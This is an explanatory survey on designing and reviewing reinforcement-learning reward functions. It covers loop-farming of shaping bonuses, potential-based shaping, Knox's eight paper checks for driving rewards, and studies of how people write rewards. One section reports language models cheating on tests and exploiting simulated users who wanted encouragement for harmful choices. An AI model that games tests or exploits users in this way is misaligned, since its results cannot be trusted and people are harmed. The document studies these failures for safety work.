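Hints cause the most trouble when an agent can collect them repeatedly. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a soccer agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and might learn to touch it again and again instead of trying to win.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each step towards a goal and loses nothing for steps away. By stepping forward and back repeatedly, it can earn a point every two steps. It earns 500 points this way in an episode of 1,000 steps, and with no step limit the total grows forever. If it walks straight to a goal ten steps away, it earns 10 points plus whatever the goal is worth, and then the episode ends.

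Discounting limits what the loop can pay, but it may not be enough. Imagine the agent is one step from the goal. Stepping onto it pays 1 point plus the goal reward. Stepping away and back for ever pays, with γ = 0.99,

$$0.99 + 0.99^3 + 0.99^5 + \dots = \frac{0.99}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 49.7$$

So pacing is the better policy unless the goal is worth more than about 49 points. A designer might set the goal reward at 10, thinking that ten times the hint reward is enough, but the agent would then earn the most reward by never reaching the goal.

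Penalizing the agent for each step doesn't necessarily help either. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), the agent loses 1 point per step, gets 100 for reaching the goal, and gets a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward nets 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent still gains a point each time it steps forward and back.

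The slides also quote a real case from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) at first rewarded an agent for riding towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Giving a bonus only once prevents this kind of farming, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change which route the agent prefers.

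### Hints that cancel around a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that can't be farmed. The designer gives every state *s* a potential Φ(s), usually higher for states closer to the goal, and adds this to the ordinary reward whenever the agent moves from *s* to *s′*:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Leave out discounting for the moment by setting γ to 1. For the plug, Φ could be minus the distance to the socket in centimetres. Moving from 5 centimetres to 4 then pays 1 point, and moving back costs 1 point. For a loop from A to B to C and back to A, the hints add up to

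$$[\Phi(B) - \Phi(A)] + [\Phi(C) - \Phi(B)] + [\Phi(A) - \Phi(C)] = 0$$

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is zero for a loop of any length.

With discounting, the terms cancel over the whole episode instead. Writing F₀ for the hint at the first step, F₁ for the next and so on, the discounted hints over T steps add up to

$$F_0 + \gamma F_1 + \gamma^2 F_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} F_{T-1} = \gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

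As time passes, the first term on the right shrinks towards zero, leaving a total that depends only on where the agent started. Individual steps can still earn reward. With γ = 0.99, a gripper that sits still 5 centimetres from the socket earns 0.05 at every step, or 0.05 / 0.01 = 5 points over an endless episode. A gripper that goes straight to the socket also collects exactly 5 points in hints, so sitting still gives no advantage. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that steps within a loop may earn reward, but no policy can raise its return by looping.

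The proof uses the recursive rule for Q-values. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives

$$Q(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + F(s,s') + \gamma \max_{a'}\bigl(Q(s',a') - \Phi(s')\bigr)\right]$$

This is the same rule with r + F as the reward and Q − Φ as the value. The hints therefore change the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best, and the same policies are optimal with and without the hints. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling, any other change to the reward may lead to a best policy that does worse at the original task, unless the designer knows more about that task.

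Sutton and Barto advise putting knowledge into the initial value function. Designers who use potential-based hints are more or less following this advice. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, a 2003 proof shows that such hints are equivalent to starting with the potential function Φ as the value function, at least for a learner that stores a separate value for each state.

### What the theorem doesn't promise

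The theorem covers only the effect of adding hints, so any fault in the original reward remains. Potential-based hints added to the CoastRunners score would not have made finishing the race worth more than staying in the lagoon. The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning or safe behaviour during training.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this on agents crossing a small grid through a single gap in either a wall or a strip of lava. With a bonus for reducing the straight-line distance to the goal and no penalty for moving away, none of the 20 runs learned either task, and the trained agents went round in loops in almost every episode. Using the same straight-line distance as a potential, they got success rates of 97% at the wall and 61% at the lava, no clear improvement on the 100% and 76% from a sparse reward with no hints.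 A potential based on the shortest open path did better at the lava, with 93%. The potential form stopped the hints from ruining training, but the hints only helped once the potential took account of the obstacle.

The straight-line potential also raised the share of episodes that ended in the lava during the first 500,000 training steps, from 23% under the sparse reward to 53%. The potential has to be zero wherever an episode ends, and here it was negative everywhere else, so stepping into the lava earned an immediate bonus. Halfway to the goal, this bonus was about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the hints add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never the best policy. But an untrained critic hasn't learned that, and on a real robot those early deaths could damage parts.

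### Do more capable agents exploit flaws more?

Pan and colleagues studied this question in four simulated settings. Two were the epidemic and the motorway, and the others were Riverraid, an Atari game about flying over a river, and insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes. They wrote nine flawed proxies across the four settings and trained networks whose sizes varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

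| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
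| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of the patient's costs | Yes | No |

In the sudden cases, networks above a certain size switched to a different behaviour, such as stopping the car on the slip road. Pan and colleagues also made agents more capable in other ways, such as finer control or longer training, and this tended to lower the true reward too. Larger networks had not exploited the Riverraid proxy that undervalued smooth movement, but longer training lowered the true reward even with that proxy.

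Most of the flawed proxies would have looked reasonable in a quick test, because they were usually positively correlated with the true reward across trial runs, even in some cases where agents went on to exploit them. The researchers also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector they tested did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one task.

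In later work on language models, reward hacking did not consistently increase with model size, as Pan and colleagues had expected it to. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to satisfy simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement for harmful choices. Larger models exploited these users less when playing a life coach (the rank correlation with size was −0.84), but more when giving general advice (+0.81) or answering political questions (+0.72).

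Coding models show the opposite trend to Pan and colleagues' agents. *SpecBench* (2026) compares models' scores on tests they can see with their scores on hidden tests of the same specification. The gap was smaller for stronger models, but no model eliminated it. Training methods may matter more than size. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), two Claude models never cheated, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated in 13.9% of cases. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, notes that DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with reinforcement learning to produce R1-Zero, cheated in only 0.6%. The survey does not draw any general conclusion about scale from such comparisons.

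These language models had already had extensive other training, including safety training, while Pan and colleagues' agents learned only from the flawed reward. Pan and colleagues' results are therefore probably the better guide for an engineer training a control policy from scratch. That engineer can't assume that a reward that worked with a small network or in a short run will keep working with a larger network or in a longer run. A policy that starts from demonstrations falls somewhere between the two cases. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports that, in environments from Pan and colleagues' work, a penalty for moving away from the situations that a base policy visits improved the true reward.

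### Why a person should check the reward

A person has to compare the reward with what the designer wants, because that usually isn't written down. Researchers can measure how far one reward function is from another, but Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) point out in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* that this requires a correct reward to compare against. An engineer who had one would simply train on it. In the epidemic example, no program could have detected that political cost was missing unless somebody had specified that it mattered.

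A written reward is also much easier to inspect than the policy it produces. Michaud and colleagues expect objectives to stay fairly simple while the ways of achieving them grow more complicated. They borrow an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a visitor whose friend is driving to the airport can't predict the turns but can predict the destination. When a trained robot fails, reading the reward also lets a reviewer distinguish a wrong reward from unsuccessful training, which otherwise look the same.

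Human review can also catch flaws before training, when they take a minute to correct. If an engineer finds a flaw after training, they have to correct it and train again, which for Luo and colleagues' timing belt would mean another six hours with an operator at the controls. The robot may also have broken something in the meantime. Michaud and colleagues likewise want to find faults before training, and certainly before deployment, although they don't measure how much this saves. The argument for review is strongest for real robots. In a fast simulation, it may be quicker to train an agent and see what it does.

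### What a reader can't see on the page

The CoastRunners scoring rule, which gives points for hitting targets, looks reasonable. But the boat could keep scoring by circling in a lagoon where three targets reappeared just as it came round again. To predict this, a reviewer would have needed to know the map and the timing, and to compare the points from circling with the points from finishing. The motorway reward is similar, because stopping the car earns more reward only when enough other cars are on the main road. In general, the behaviour a reward produces depends on the dynamics (how the world responds to each action) and on sums over hundreds of steps, and neither is written in the formula.

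Small reward terms can add up over an episode. Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that three of their ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned to get through the wall when the agent had a narrow view. The hints included a bonus of roughly a hundredth of a point at each step, even if the agent only turned on the spot. Before discounting, an episode that ran out of time in these runs collected about 2.5 to 2.8 points, while one that reached the goal collected about 2.1. When the researchers reversed the sign of the bonus, two of ten runs still failed, so it wasn't the whole explanation. A careful reviewer could have found the term without being able to predict its effect.

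Reviewers can also be wrong about the dynamics. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes an agent with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor who has mixed up the switches will write a reward that sends the agent to the unsafe state, and checking it again won't help, because it matches what the supervisor believes. Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that no reward could both work and look right to this supervisor. That seems to hold only if the reward depends on which switch the agent presses. A reward for ending up in the safe state would work whichever switch led there, which is another reason to reward outcomes instead of the expected method.

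People may also ignore outcomes they think are impossible. Mechergui and Sreedharan give the example of a robot jumping onto a table. Reviewers look for failures they can imagine, so a reviewer who pictures the robot the same way as whoever wrote the reward will probably miss the same failures. It makes sense to ask someone who knows the robot well and didn't write the reward.

Michaud and colleagues showed how hard it is to predict behaviour from a reward function, even after finding a real fault in it. They trained a neural network to reproduce a simple reward: 1 when the agent reaches a goal square in a grid, and 0 otherwise. They then used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, to guess what it had learned. The network seemed to output 1 whenever no goal square was visible, which usually meant that the agent was standing on the goal.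 Hand-made test images confirmed this. The output was close to 1 when the goal was removed altogether, and close to 0 when there were two goals and the agent was on one of them.

Agents that trained on this faulty reward in a grid with two goals did almost as well as agents that trained on the correct one, even though the error looks serious. The size of an error in the reward values doesn't reliably predict its effect. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 doesn't change the best policy, but swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may change the policy a lot, even when the two values are close.

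Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods could give people "a false sense of security", because they can reveal problems but aren't guaranteed to. The warning also applies to hand-written rewards. A formula or a short program is far easier to read than the neural networks they inspected, but it is just as hard to predict what behaviour it will produce. If engineers watch the training less closely because a reviewer approved the reward, the review could do more harm than good.

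A reviewer might not notice from reading a reward function that pacing earns more than reaching a goal worth 10 points, but a short calculation shows it. Reviewers can do eight checks of this sort on paper before training starts. Even experts make mistakes with rewards often enough that checking should continue after a clean result.

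## Checking a reward function on paper before training

Knox and colleagues developed the eight checks and tried them on published reward functions for self-driving cars. A reviewer needs the reward function, the rules for ending an episode, a few imagined episodes and some arithmetic. The checks don't depend on the learning algorithm, so a reviewer can do most of them before anyone has built an agent.

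| Check | What the reviewer does | What counts as failure | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Looks for terms that reward a way of doing the job instead of its outcome | The designer has neither used a shaping method known to be safe nor given a convincing argument | Remove the term, switch to a safe method, or keep the hints in a separate function and report both totals |
| 2. Order of preference | Calculates the returns of two episodes that everyone would rank the same way | The worse episode scores higher | Change the reward until the order matches |
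| 3. Risk tolerance | Finds the failure rate at which attempting the task scores the same as not attempting it | People would not accept that rate | Change the sizes of the rewards and penalties |
| 4. Loopholes | Looks at unwanted habits in trained policies | The reward pays for them | Stop paying for them |
| 5. Missing outcomes | Lists the outcomes that matter and looks for each in the formula | One is absent | Add it |
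| 6. Redundant terms | Looks for terms that measure the same outcome | Two or more overlap | Remove the overlap |
| 7. Trial and error | Asks how the designer chose the terms and weights | The designer adjusted them to make trained agents perform better | Use observed behaviour only to measure outcomes better, or to tune separate hints |
| 8. Incomplete description | Looks for the formula, the ending rules, the discount factor and the length of a time step | Any of these is missing | Write them all down, with reasons |

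Failing any of the first four checks means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the last four is only a warning. In the 2023 journal version, Knox and colleagues reclassified missing outcomes from a warning to a fault. That seems right, because training gives an agent no reason to protect anything the reward leaves out.

The fourth check starts from what trained policies do, so it doesn't quite fit a review before training. But a reviewer can take bad behaviors seen in earlier projects, such as circling in a lagoon or pacing beside a goal, and ask whether this reward function would also encourage them.

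### A crash against a parked car

Suppose a designer gives a self-driving car 1 point per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip, gives it nothing for staying parked, and subtracts C points for a crash. The reviewer imagines three episodes: the car arrives, it stays parked, or it drives well for 5 kilometres and then crashes. Almost everyone would rank them in that order, from best to worst.

With a crash penalty of C = 3, arriving scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and crashing scores 5 − 3 = 2. Crashing scores higher than staying parked, so the reward fails the second check. Any penalty below 5 fails in the same way. On a 100-kilometre trip, the penalty would have to exceed 50, so a reward that passes on a short test route can fail on a longer one.

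In the 2024 lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox calls this kind of comparison the most powerful method he knows for finding a misaligned reward. It only works where people agree on the ranking, as they usually do about crashes. The earlier plug-formula calculation, where the gripper scored worse at 1 millimetre from its target than at 10, was the same kind of comparison.

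### The crash rate at which driving breaks even

A reward function can rank success, staying idle and crashing in the right order and still encourage reckless driving. In one of Knox's examples, success scores 10, staying idle scores 0 and a crash scores −50. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes the other 10% has an expected return of 9 − 5 = 4, which is higher than the return for staying idle, even though few people would ride in a car that crashed on 10% of its trips.

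The third check finds the point where the two options are equal. Let p be the probability that the car completes the trip, and 1 − p the probability that it crashes halfway. For a trip of D kilometres, driving and parking score the same when

$$p\,D + (1-p)\left(\frac{D}{2} - C\right) = 0$$

With D = 10 and C = 20, a crash halfway scores −15, so the indifference probability p solves 10p = 15(1 − p), which gives p = 0.6. A car that completes just over 60% of its trips and crashes halfway through the rest scores better than a parked one.

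A crash rate per trip is hard to judge, so Knox and colleagues convert it to kilometres per crash. At p = 0.6, the car covers 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 kilometres on an average trip and has 0.4 crashes, which is one crash per 20 kilometres. This equals C, and rearranging the equation shows why:

$$C = \frac{p\,D + (1-p)\,D/2}{1-p}$$

The top of the fraction is the average distance driven per trip, and the bottom is the average number of crashes per trip. If a reward gives 1 point per kilometre, nothing for parking, and a penalty of C points per crash, then a car that drives K kilometres and crashes N times gets K − CN points, which is positive only if K/N is greater than C. So driving breaks even at C kilometres per crash, regardless of how long the trip is or where the crash happens.

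A designer can also use this result in reverse. If the car should stay parked unless it can drive 100,000 kilometres per crash, then C has to be 100,000. Knox sketches a design procedure along these lines, although he says that there are no validated best practices yet:

1. Choose the fewest outcomes that distinguish better episodes from worse ones, and find a score for each time step that adds up to the right total.
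2. Combine them in a simple formula, preferably a weighted sum.
3. Adjust the weights until the formula ranks gambles between outcomes as people would.
4. Evaluate the result, and go back if it reveals a mistake.

He also recommends rewards whose totals a person can interpret. If an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal, the return is minus the number of steps taken. If it gets 1 for winning and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the probability of winning.

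The plug reward of 1 for a live connection has this second form if there is no discount factor. Suppose the engineer adds a penalty of C for cracking the socket, and every attempt ends with a live connection even if the socket cracks. If the robot cracks a share q of the sockets, an average attempt scores 1 − qC, which is better than doing nothing whenever q is below 1/C. With C = 5, the robot can crack almost one socket in five and still score higher on average than if it did nothing.

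A penalty that matches people's caution may be hard to learn from. Suppose a cloned driving policy crashes once per 1,000 kilometres and the crash penalty C is 100,000. An average 10-kilometre trip scores about 10 − 1,000 = −990, so reinforcement learning can immediately improve the score by leaving the car parked. That is the right decision on a public road, but a car parked in a simulator gets no driving practice. This may be one reason designers choose small penalties.

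### The same reward under the other checks

The driving reward also fails the fourth check if it gives 1 point for each kilometre driven. A car that goes round the block for 100 kilometres would earn 100 points, ten times as many as one that drives straight to its destination. Giving 1 point for each kilometre by which the remaining distance shrinks fixes this. The car then loses as many points driving away from the destination as it earns driving back, as with potential-based shaping, so a completed trip always earns 10.

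Whether a reward per kilometre counts as shaping depends on the purpose of the trip. A taxi passenger gains nothing from being left halfway, so for a taxi it looks like shaping. The designer could instead give all 10 points on arrival. Crashing halfway would then score −C, and the reward function would pass the second check for any penalty C above zero.

However, removing the hint barely changes the risk tolerance. The indifference equation becomes 10p = (1 − p)C, which gives a break-even distance of C + 5 kilometres per crash. With C = 3, the reward now ranks the three episodes correctly, so a reviewer who stopped after the second check would approve it, even though it makes driving worthwhile for a car that crashes every 9 kilometres.

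The fifth check is easiest if the reviewer lists the outcomes before looking at the formula. For driving, Knox and colleagues' list includes travel time, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on pedestrians, cyclists and the climate. The example reward covers only distance and crashes, so a car that reaches its destination at walking pace earns the full 10 points, and scraping a bollard loses as many points as hitting a cyclist.

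A redundant term can change the risk tolerance even if the crash penalty stays the same. Suppose the designer adds a small speed bonus at each step, which adds up to another point per kilometre. Speed and distance per step are nearly the same measurement, so the car now earns 2 points per kilometre for driving that used to earn 1. With C = 20, the break-even point falls from 20 kilometres per crash to 10.

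Missing details can make the second check impossible. In 2018, Isele and colleagues published a reward function for crossing intersections. The car loses 0.01 points at every step and 10 for a collision, and gains 1 for getting across. A parked car loses 10 points in 1,000 steps, so parking beats crashing if the episode ends well before then, but crashing at once is better if the episode can last longer. A reviewer needs the time limit to know which applies.

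### Discounting and clipping

These calculations add up the rewards without discounting, but the algorithm that trains the agent usually discounts them. Suppose the car takes ten actions a second, drives at 50 kilometres an hour, and crashes halfway through the trip, after six minutes or 3,600 steps. With γ = 0.99, the crash penalty is multiplied by 0.99^3600, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, when valued from the start of the trip. The discounted points earned before the crash total about 0.14, so the crash trip scores better than parking even with a penalty of a million.

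The trained car would still brake for an obstacle, because a crash one second away counts for about 90% of its full penalty. But the penalty would do little to discourage turning onto an icy road where the car will skid and crash a minute later, since that crash counts for only 0.24%. Knox suggests calculating how far ahead a reward falls to 10% of its value, which here is 23 seconds. He also recommends leaving discounting out of the definition of any task that has a natural end, and treating the algorithm's discount factor as a separate setting.

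Some algorithms also clip rewards, cutting off values outside a fixed range. Knox gives the example of a reward with 1 point for arriving and −1,000,000 for a collision. Without clipping, the average reward for driving is zero when about one trip in a million ends in a collision. If the algorithm clips every reward to between −1 and 1, a collision subtracts only 1 point, and the average is zero when one trip in two ends in a collision. A reviewer therefore has to check the rewards the learner receives as well as those in the reward file.

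### Nine driving rewards and a drunk teenager

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, most from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They chose ten for closer study and wrote to the researchers for missing details. Nine of the ten papers lacked part of the problem description and so failed the eighth check.

Thirteen papers clearly used shaping, and two more arguably did. The shaping hints encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, overtake, or keep their distance from other vehicles. Of the ten rewards studied closely, eight were shaped. None of those eight papers described the hints separately from the true reward or used a recognised safe method. Two acknowledged the shaping, and one mentioned that it might do harm.

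Knox and colleagues had enough information to calculate returns for nine rewards. Seven gave a higher return to a drive that crashed halfway than to a car that stayed parked. The formulas on Knox's slides help explain why. In a reward published by Min and colleagues in 2019, a collision subtracts 10 points and a car at 80 kilometres an hour earns 1 point per step, so ten steps at that speed offset a crash. In one from Wang and colleagues (2020), a collision subtracts 50 points, but a parked car also loses 50 points when it runs out of time.

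One of the seven failing rewards came from a racing game. The ranking isn't obviously wrong there, because a parked car is certain to lose and a crash hurts nobody. Without it, six of eight rewards failed.

Knox and colleagues then compared the break-even points with estimated crash records for American drivers. Under all nine rewards, a car could crash more often than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old is estimated to and still score better than a parked car. The seven rewards that favoured the crash have no break-even point, because even a car that crashes on every trip scores better than a parked one. The other two passed the second check, but their break-even points were still below the drunk teenager's estimated distance between crashes.

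Eight research teams described by email how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. Knox and colleagues treat this as a warning sign rather than a fault, because using trial and error doesn't prove that the resulting reward is wrong. The consequences of designing rewards this way had hardly been studied at the time.

### How much a clean result is worth

A reward that fails the preference check almost certainly has a fault, because it has ranked at least one pair of episodes in the wrong order. Passing the check is much weaker evidence that the reward is sound, because the reviewer has compared only two or three imagined episodes, while the agent may try millions, including some that nobody would think of.

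The survey results also depend on choices Knox and colleagues made. They picked the crash, the parked car and the point of the crash, and they had to assume speeds, routes and other traffic to calculate a return from each formula. They acknowledge that judging what counts as shaping is subjective when a paper doesn't define the true reward. They call their selection of the ten papers they studied closely "arbitrary". Different choices would change some of the numbers but probably not the main result, since a crash halfway through a drive is an ordinary case to consider.

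It is less clear how much these faults affected the trained cars. Most of the time, a car that avoids crashing also gets further and earns more reward, so an agent may learn to drive fairly safely even if the crash penalty is very small. The penalty matters when safety and progress conflict, for example when the car is deciding whether to pull into a narrow gap in traffic. The survey doesn't test whether the checks lead to better drivers, which would require training agents on the original and repaired rewards and comparing their crashes and completed trips.

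Reviewers can make mistakes too. One of Knox's slides shows a reward from the CARLA driving simulator with two terms described as overlapping the sidewalk. One subtracts 2 points and the other adds 2, so they would cancel. The second term was presumably meant to penalize driving in the oncoming lane, which Knox lists elsewhere as something this reward discourages. A second reviewer seems worth the time, since even a specialist in reward design can make this kind of mistake.

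Even with these limits, the checks are worth doing. The first three take perhaps an hour for a short reward function, and Knox and colleagues used them to find faults in most of the published reward functions they could test.

### Assurance guidance and Reward Reports

AMLAS is a safety engineering procedure for showing that a machine learning system is fit to use. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted it for reinforcement learning in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. Their version, AMLAS-RL, has six stages, from the safety requirements to deployment, and each stage produces evidence for a written safety argument.

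The reward comes up at several stages of AMLAS-RL. While setting the requirements, engineers consider which would be hard to express in a reward. When they build the agent, they record the reward function in a development log. A separate team then tests the trained policy against the safety requirements, using measures other than the reward, and looks for situations that might expose reward hacking. The developers don't see this team's test plan in advance. However, AMLAS-RL doesn't include Knox and colleagues' checks or require any calculation on the reward before training.

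Its own example contains an error that such a requirement could catch. A small simulated vehicle has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. It earns reward for getting closer, and the formula subtracts a penalty, which the paper gives as −10 for a collision and −0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone. Subtracting −10 adds 10, so the formula as printed gives the vehicle 10 points for a collision. The trained vehicle collided in only 7.56% of the developers' tests, so the code presumably has the right sign.

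The formal requirements have a similar problem. The paper defines outcome 2 as a collision and outcome 3 as reaching the goal, but requires a probability of at least 0.6 for outcome 2 and at most 0.1 for outcome 3. A vehicle that met these requirements as written would crash on most trips and rarely reach the goal.

With the sign corrected, the indifference test gives a more useful result. The safety requirements allow collisions on up to 10% of trips. Suppose the progress rewards for a full trip add up to R, and a crash happens halfway. Driving breaks even at a 10% collision rate when

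$$0.9R + 0.1\left(\frac{R}{2} - 10\right) = 0$$

which gives R ≈ 1.05. If progress pays more than about 1 point per trip, the reward makes driving worthwhile at a collision rate that the requirements forbid. The progress reward depends on a multiplier, β, whose value the paper doesn't state, so a reader can't tell which side of the line the example falls on.

The separate test team found a problem that nobody could have seen in the formula. When the vehicle started close to the obstacle, it reached the goal in 57.6% of trials and spent an average of 23.5 steps in unsafe zones, missing the requirements of at least 60% and at most 20 steps. Imrie and colleagues recommend revising the training and test plans. Checking the reward on paper can't replace this kind of testing, but it could have caught the printed sign error before the first trial.

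*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that developers keep updating while a system is in use. Its six sections cover basic details, the purpose of the optimisation, the people and institutions affected, the implementation, the evaluation, and maintenance. The paper includes completed examples for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, the game-playing program MuZero, film recommendations and traffic control.

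Several of the questions would give a reviewer the information needed for the eight checks. Developers must explain how they engineered the reward and chose the relative sizes of its terms, which helps the reviewer check for trial-and-error design. They must also list any measures that matter for oversight but aren't in the reward, and justify leaving them out. Finally, they describe known cases of reward hacking in the same field, which helps the reviewer look for loopholes before there is a trained policy to observe.

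A changelog records what the developers changed and why, and the report lists events that should trigger a new review. For the driving reward, a move to longer routes would be a sensible trigger, because a crash penalty that passed on 10-kilometre trips can fail on 100-kilometre ones. But a Reward Report only documents the reward, so a developer could fill in every section for the reward with C = 3 without comparing a crash with leaving the car parked.

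## How accurately people write and read reward functions

Checking a reward function by hand only works if the reviewer reasons correctly about rewards. This involves several skills, including writing a reward that leads to the intended behaviour, predicting what behaviour someone else's reward will lead to, and finding the fault in a reward that looks fine. People can be good at one and bad at another. Researchers have tested how well people write rewards in some detail, but they have done little testing of prediction and almost none of fault-finding, which is the skill a reviewer needs most.

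### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to write a reward function for a simulated world called Hungry Thirsty. The agent moves around a grid with food in one corner, water in another and a few walls in between. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

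The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty. Participants also chose a learning algorithm and its settings. They trained at least three agents and submitted their best combination of reward, algorithm and settings at the end of a one-hour session. Seventeen participants were doctoral students, seven were advanced undergraduates, and the rest were master's students and one postdoctoral researcher. They got $40 each, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

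Participants could have correctly used the task metric itself as the reward, with 1 for being fed and 0 for being hungry, and every available algorithm could learn from it. All but one added hints anyway. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 10 of 11 participants likewise preferred a dense reward to a sparse one for landing a simulated spacecraft.

To test the submitted rewards independently of how well an agent had trained, Booth and colleagues used value iteration, which computes a nearly optimal policy directly from the rules of a small world. For each of 12 layouts of food and water, they computed one policy from the submitted reward and another from the task metric, then ran both for 100 episodes. The reward was valid for that layout if both policies kept the agent fed equally well, and it passed overall only if it was valid in all 12.

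Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 (47%) were valid when they were in opposite corners, so 53% of the participants submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. The first 12 participants used a 6 × 6 grid, and four of them succeeded. Booth and colleagues saw them struggling and switched to a 4 × 4 grid, on which 10 of the remaining 18 succeeded.

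The test was strict, since a reward that produced a decent but imperfect agent would also fail. But Booth and colleagues say the best policies under the failing rewards differed significantly from what the participants intended. Most participants were students working for an hour, and a person could qualify by passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth. Engineers with more time might do better, although their tasks are usually much harder.

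### Ranking states instead of adding up rewards

Two of the failing rewards show what went wrong. Booth and colleagues identify the participants who wrote them only as P23 and P25.

| The agent is | Task metric | P23's reward | P25's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Fed, but thirsty | 1 | 0.5 | −0.35 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1 | 1 |

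P25 explained the numbers by ranking the states. Being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, so it got 1, and being both was worst, so it got −1. P25 also thought it was better to be free of thirst than free of hunger. The ranking seems a reasonable description of how pleasant each state is, but the best policy under P25's reward is to stand at the water and drink forever.

A rough calculation shows why. In the hardest layout of the smaller grid, food and water are nine steps apart. Suppose the agent drinks, walks to the food without getting thirsty, eats for about ten steps until it does get thirsty, and walks back. Ignoring discounting, and counting the whole meal at 1 point per step, P25's reward for the trip is

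$$9 \times 0.3 \;+\; 10 \times 1 \;-\; 9 \times 1 = 3.7$$

If the agent spends those 28 steps drinking instead, it earns 28 × 0.3 = 8.4. Even if it were thirsty on one step in ten while standing there, it would earn about 4.8. The trip was also lucky, because the chance of walking nine steps without getting thirsty is 0.9^9, or 39%.

P23's reward fails less obviously. The same lucky trip earns about 14 points, and so does standing at the water for 28 steps. Since most trips aren't lucky, standing still is better on average. When food and water are only three steps apart, 73% of trips reach the food in time. A successful trip then takes about 16 steps and earns about 11.4 points, compared with 8 for standing still that long. This is why P23's reward is valid in the easy layouts but not in the hard ones.

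P23 said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent would collect points at the water instead of looking for food, but still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state. Only 30% of participants mentioned reward accumulation, while 83% said something like P25's ranking. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards.

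People without technical training make the same mistake. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and keep out of the garden. After each step, the participant chose a response on a scale from a mild electric shock, through doing nothing, to a few treats. The researchers added up each person's responses around a six-step loop that followed the path and came back through the garden. For 36 of the 39, the total was positive, so a dog that only maximised this total would have gone round the loop instead of entering the house.

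Another 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. On the last day, they watched the dog walk the loop, and 24 of them still gave it more reward than punishment for doing so.

Ho and colleagues' explanation is that people use rewards to comment on an action. "Good dog" means that the step was right, and a learner who understands it that way will learn the route. A reinforcement-learning algorithm instead adds up the numbers. In 2019, Ho, Cushman and colleagues extended the experiments to people teaching learning algorithms interactively and found the same strong tendency (*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*).

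The participants could add up rewards when asked. In the first experiment, 92% said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises, which is roughly what the loop offered, to nothing at all. They apparently didn't think to apply this while choosing rewards. This is fairly good news for a reviewer, because a written instruction to compare two totals may be enough to get people to use what they already know.

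### What one trained agent can tell a reviewer

Most designers find out whether a reward works by training an agent on it. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. All the teams that answered the same question in the driving survey had also used trial and error. This can lead the designer to fit the reward to one algorithm and its settings, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but does badly on new data.

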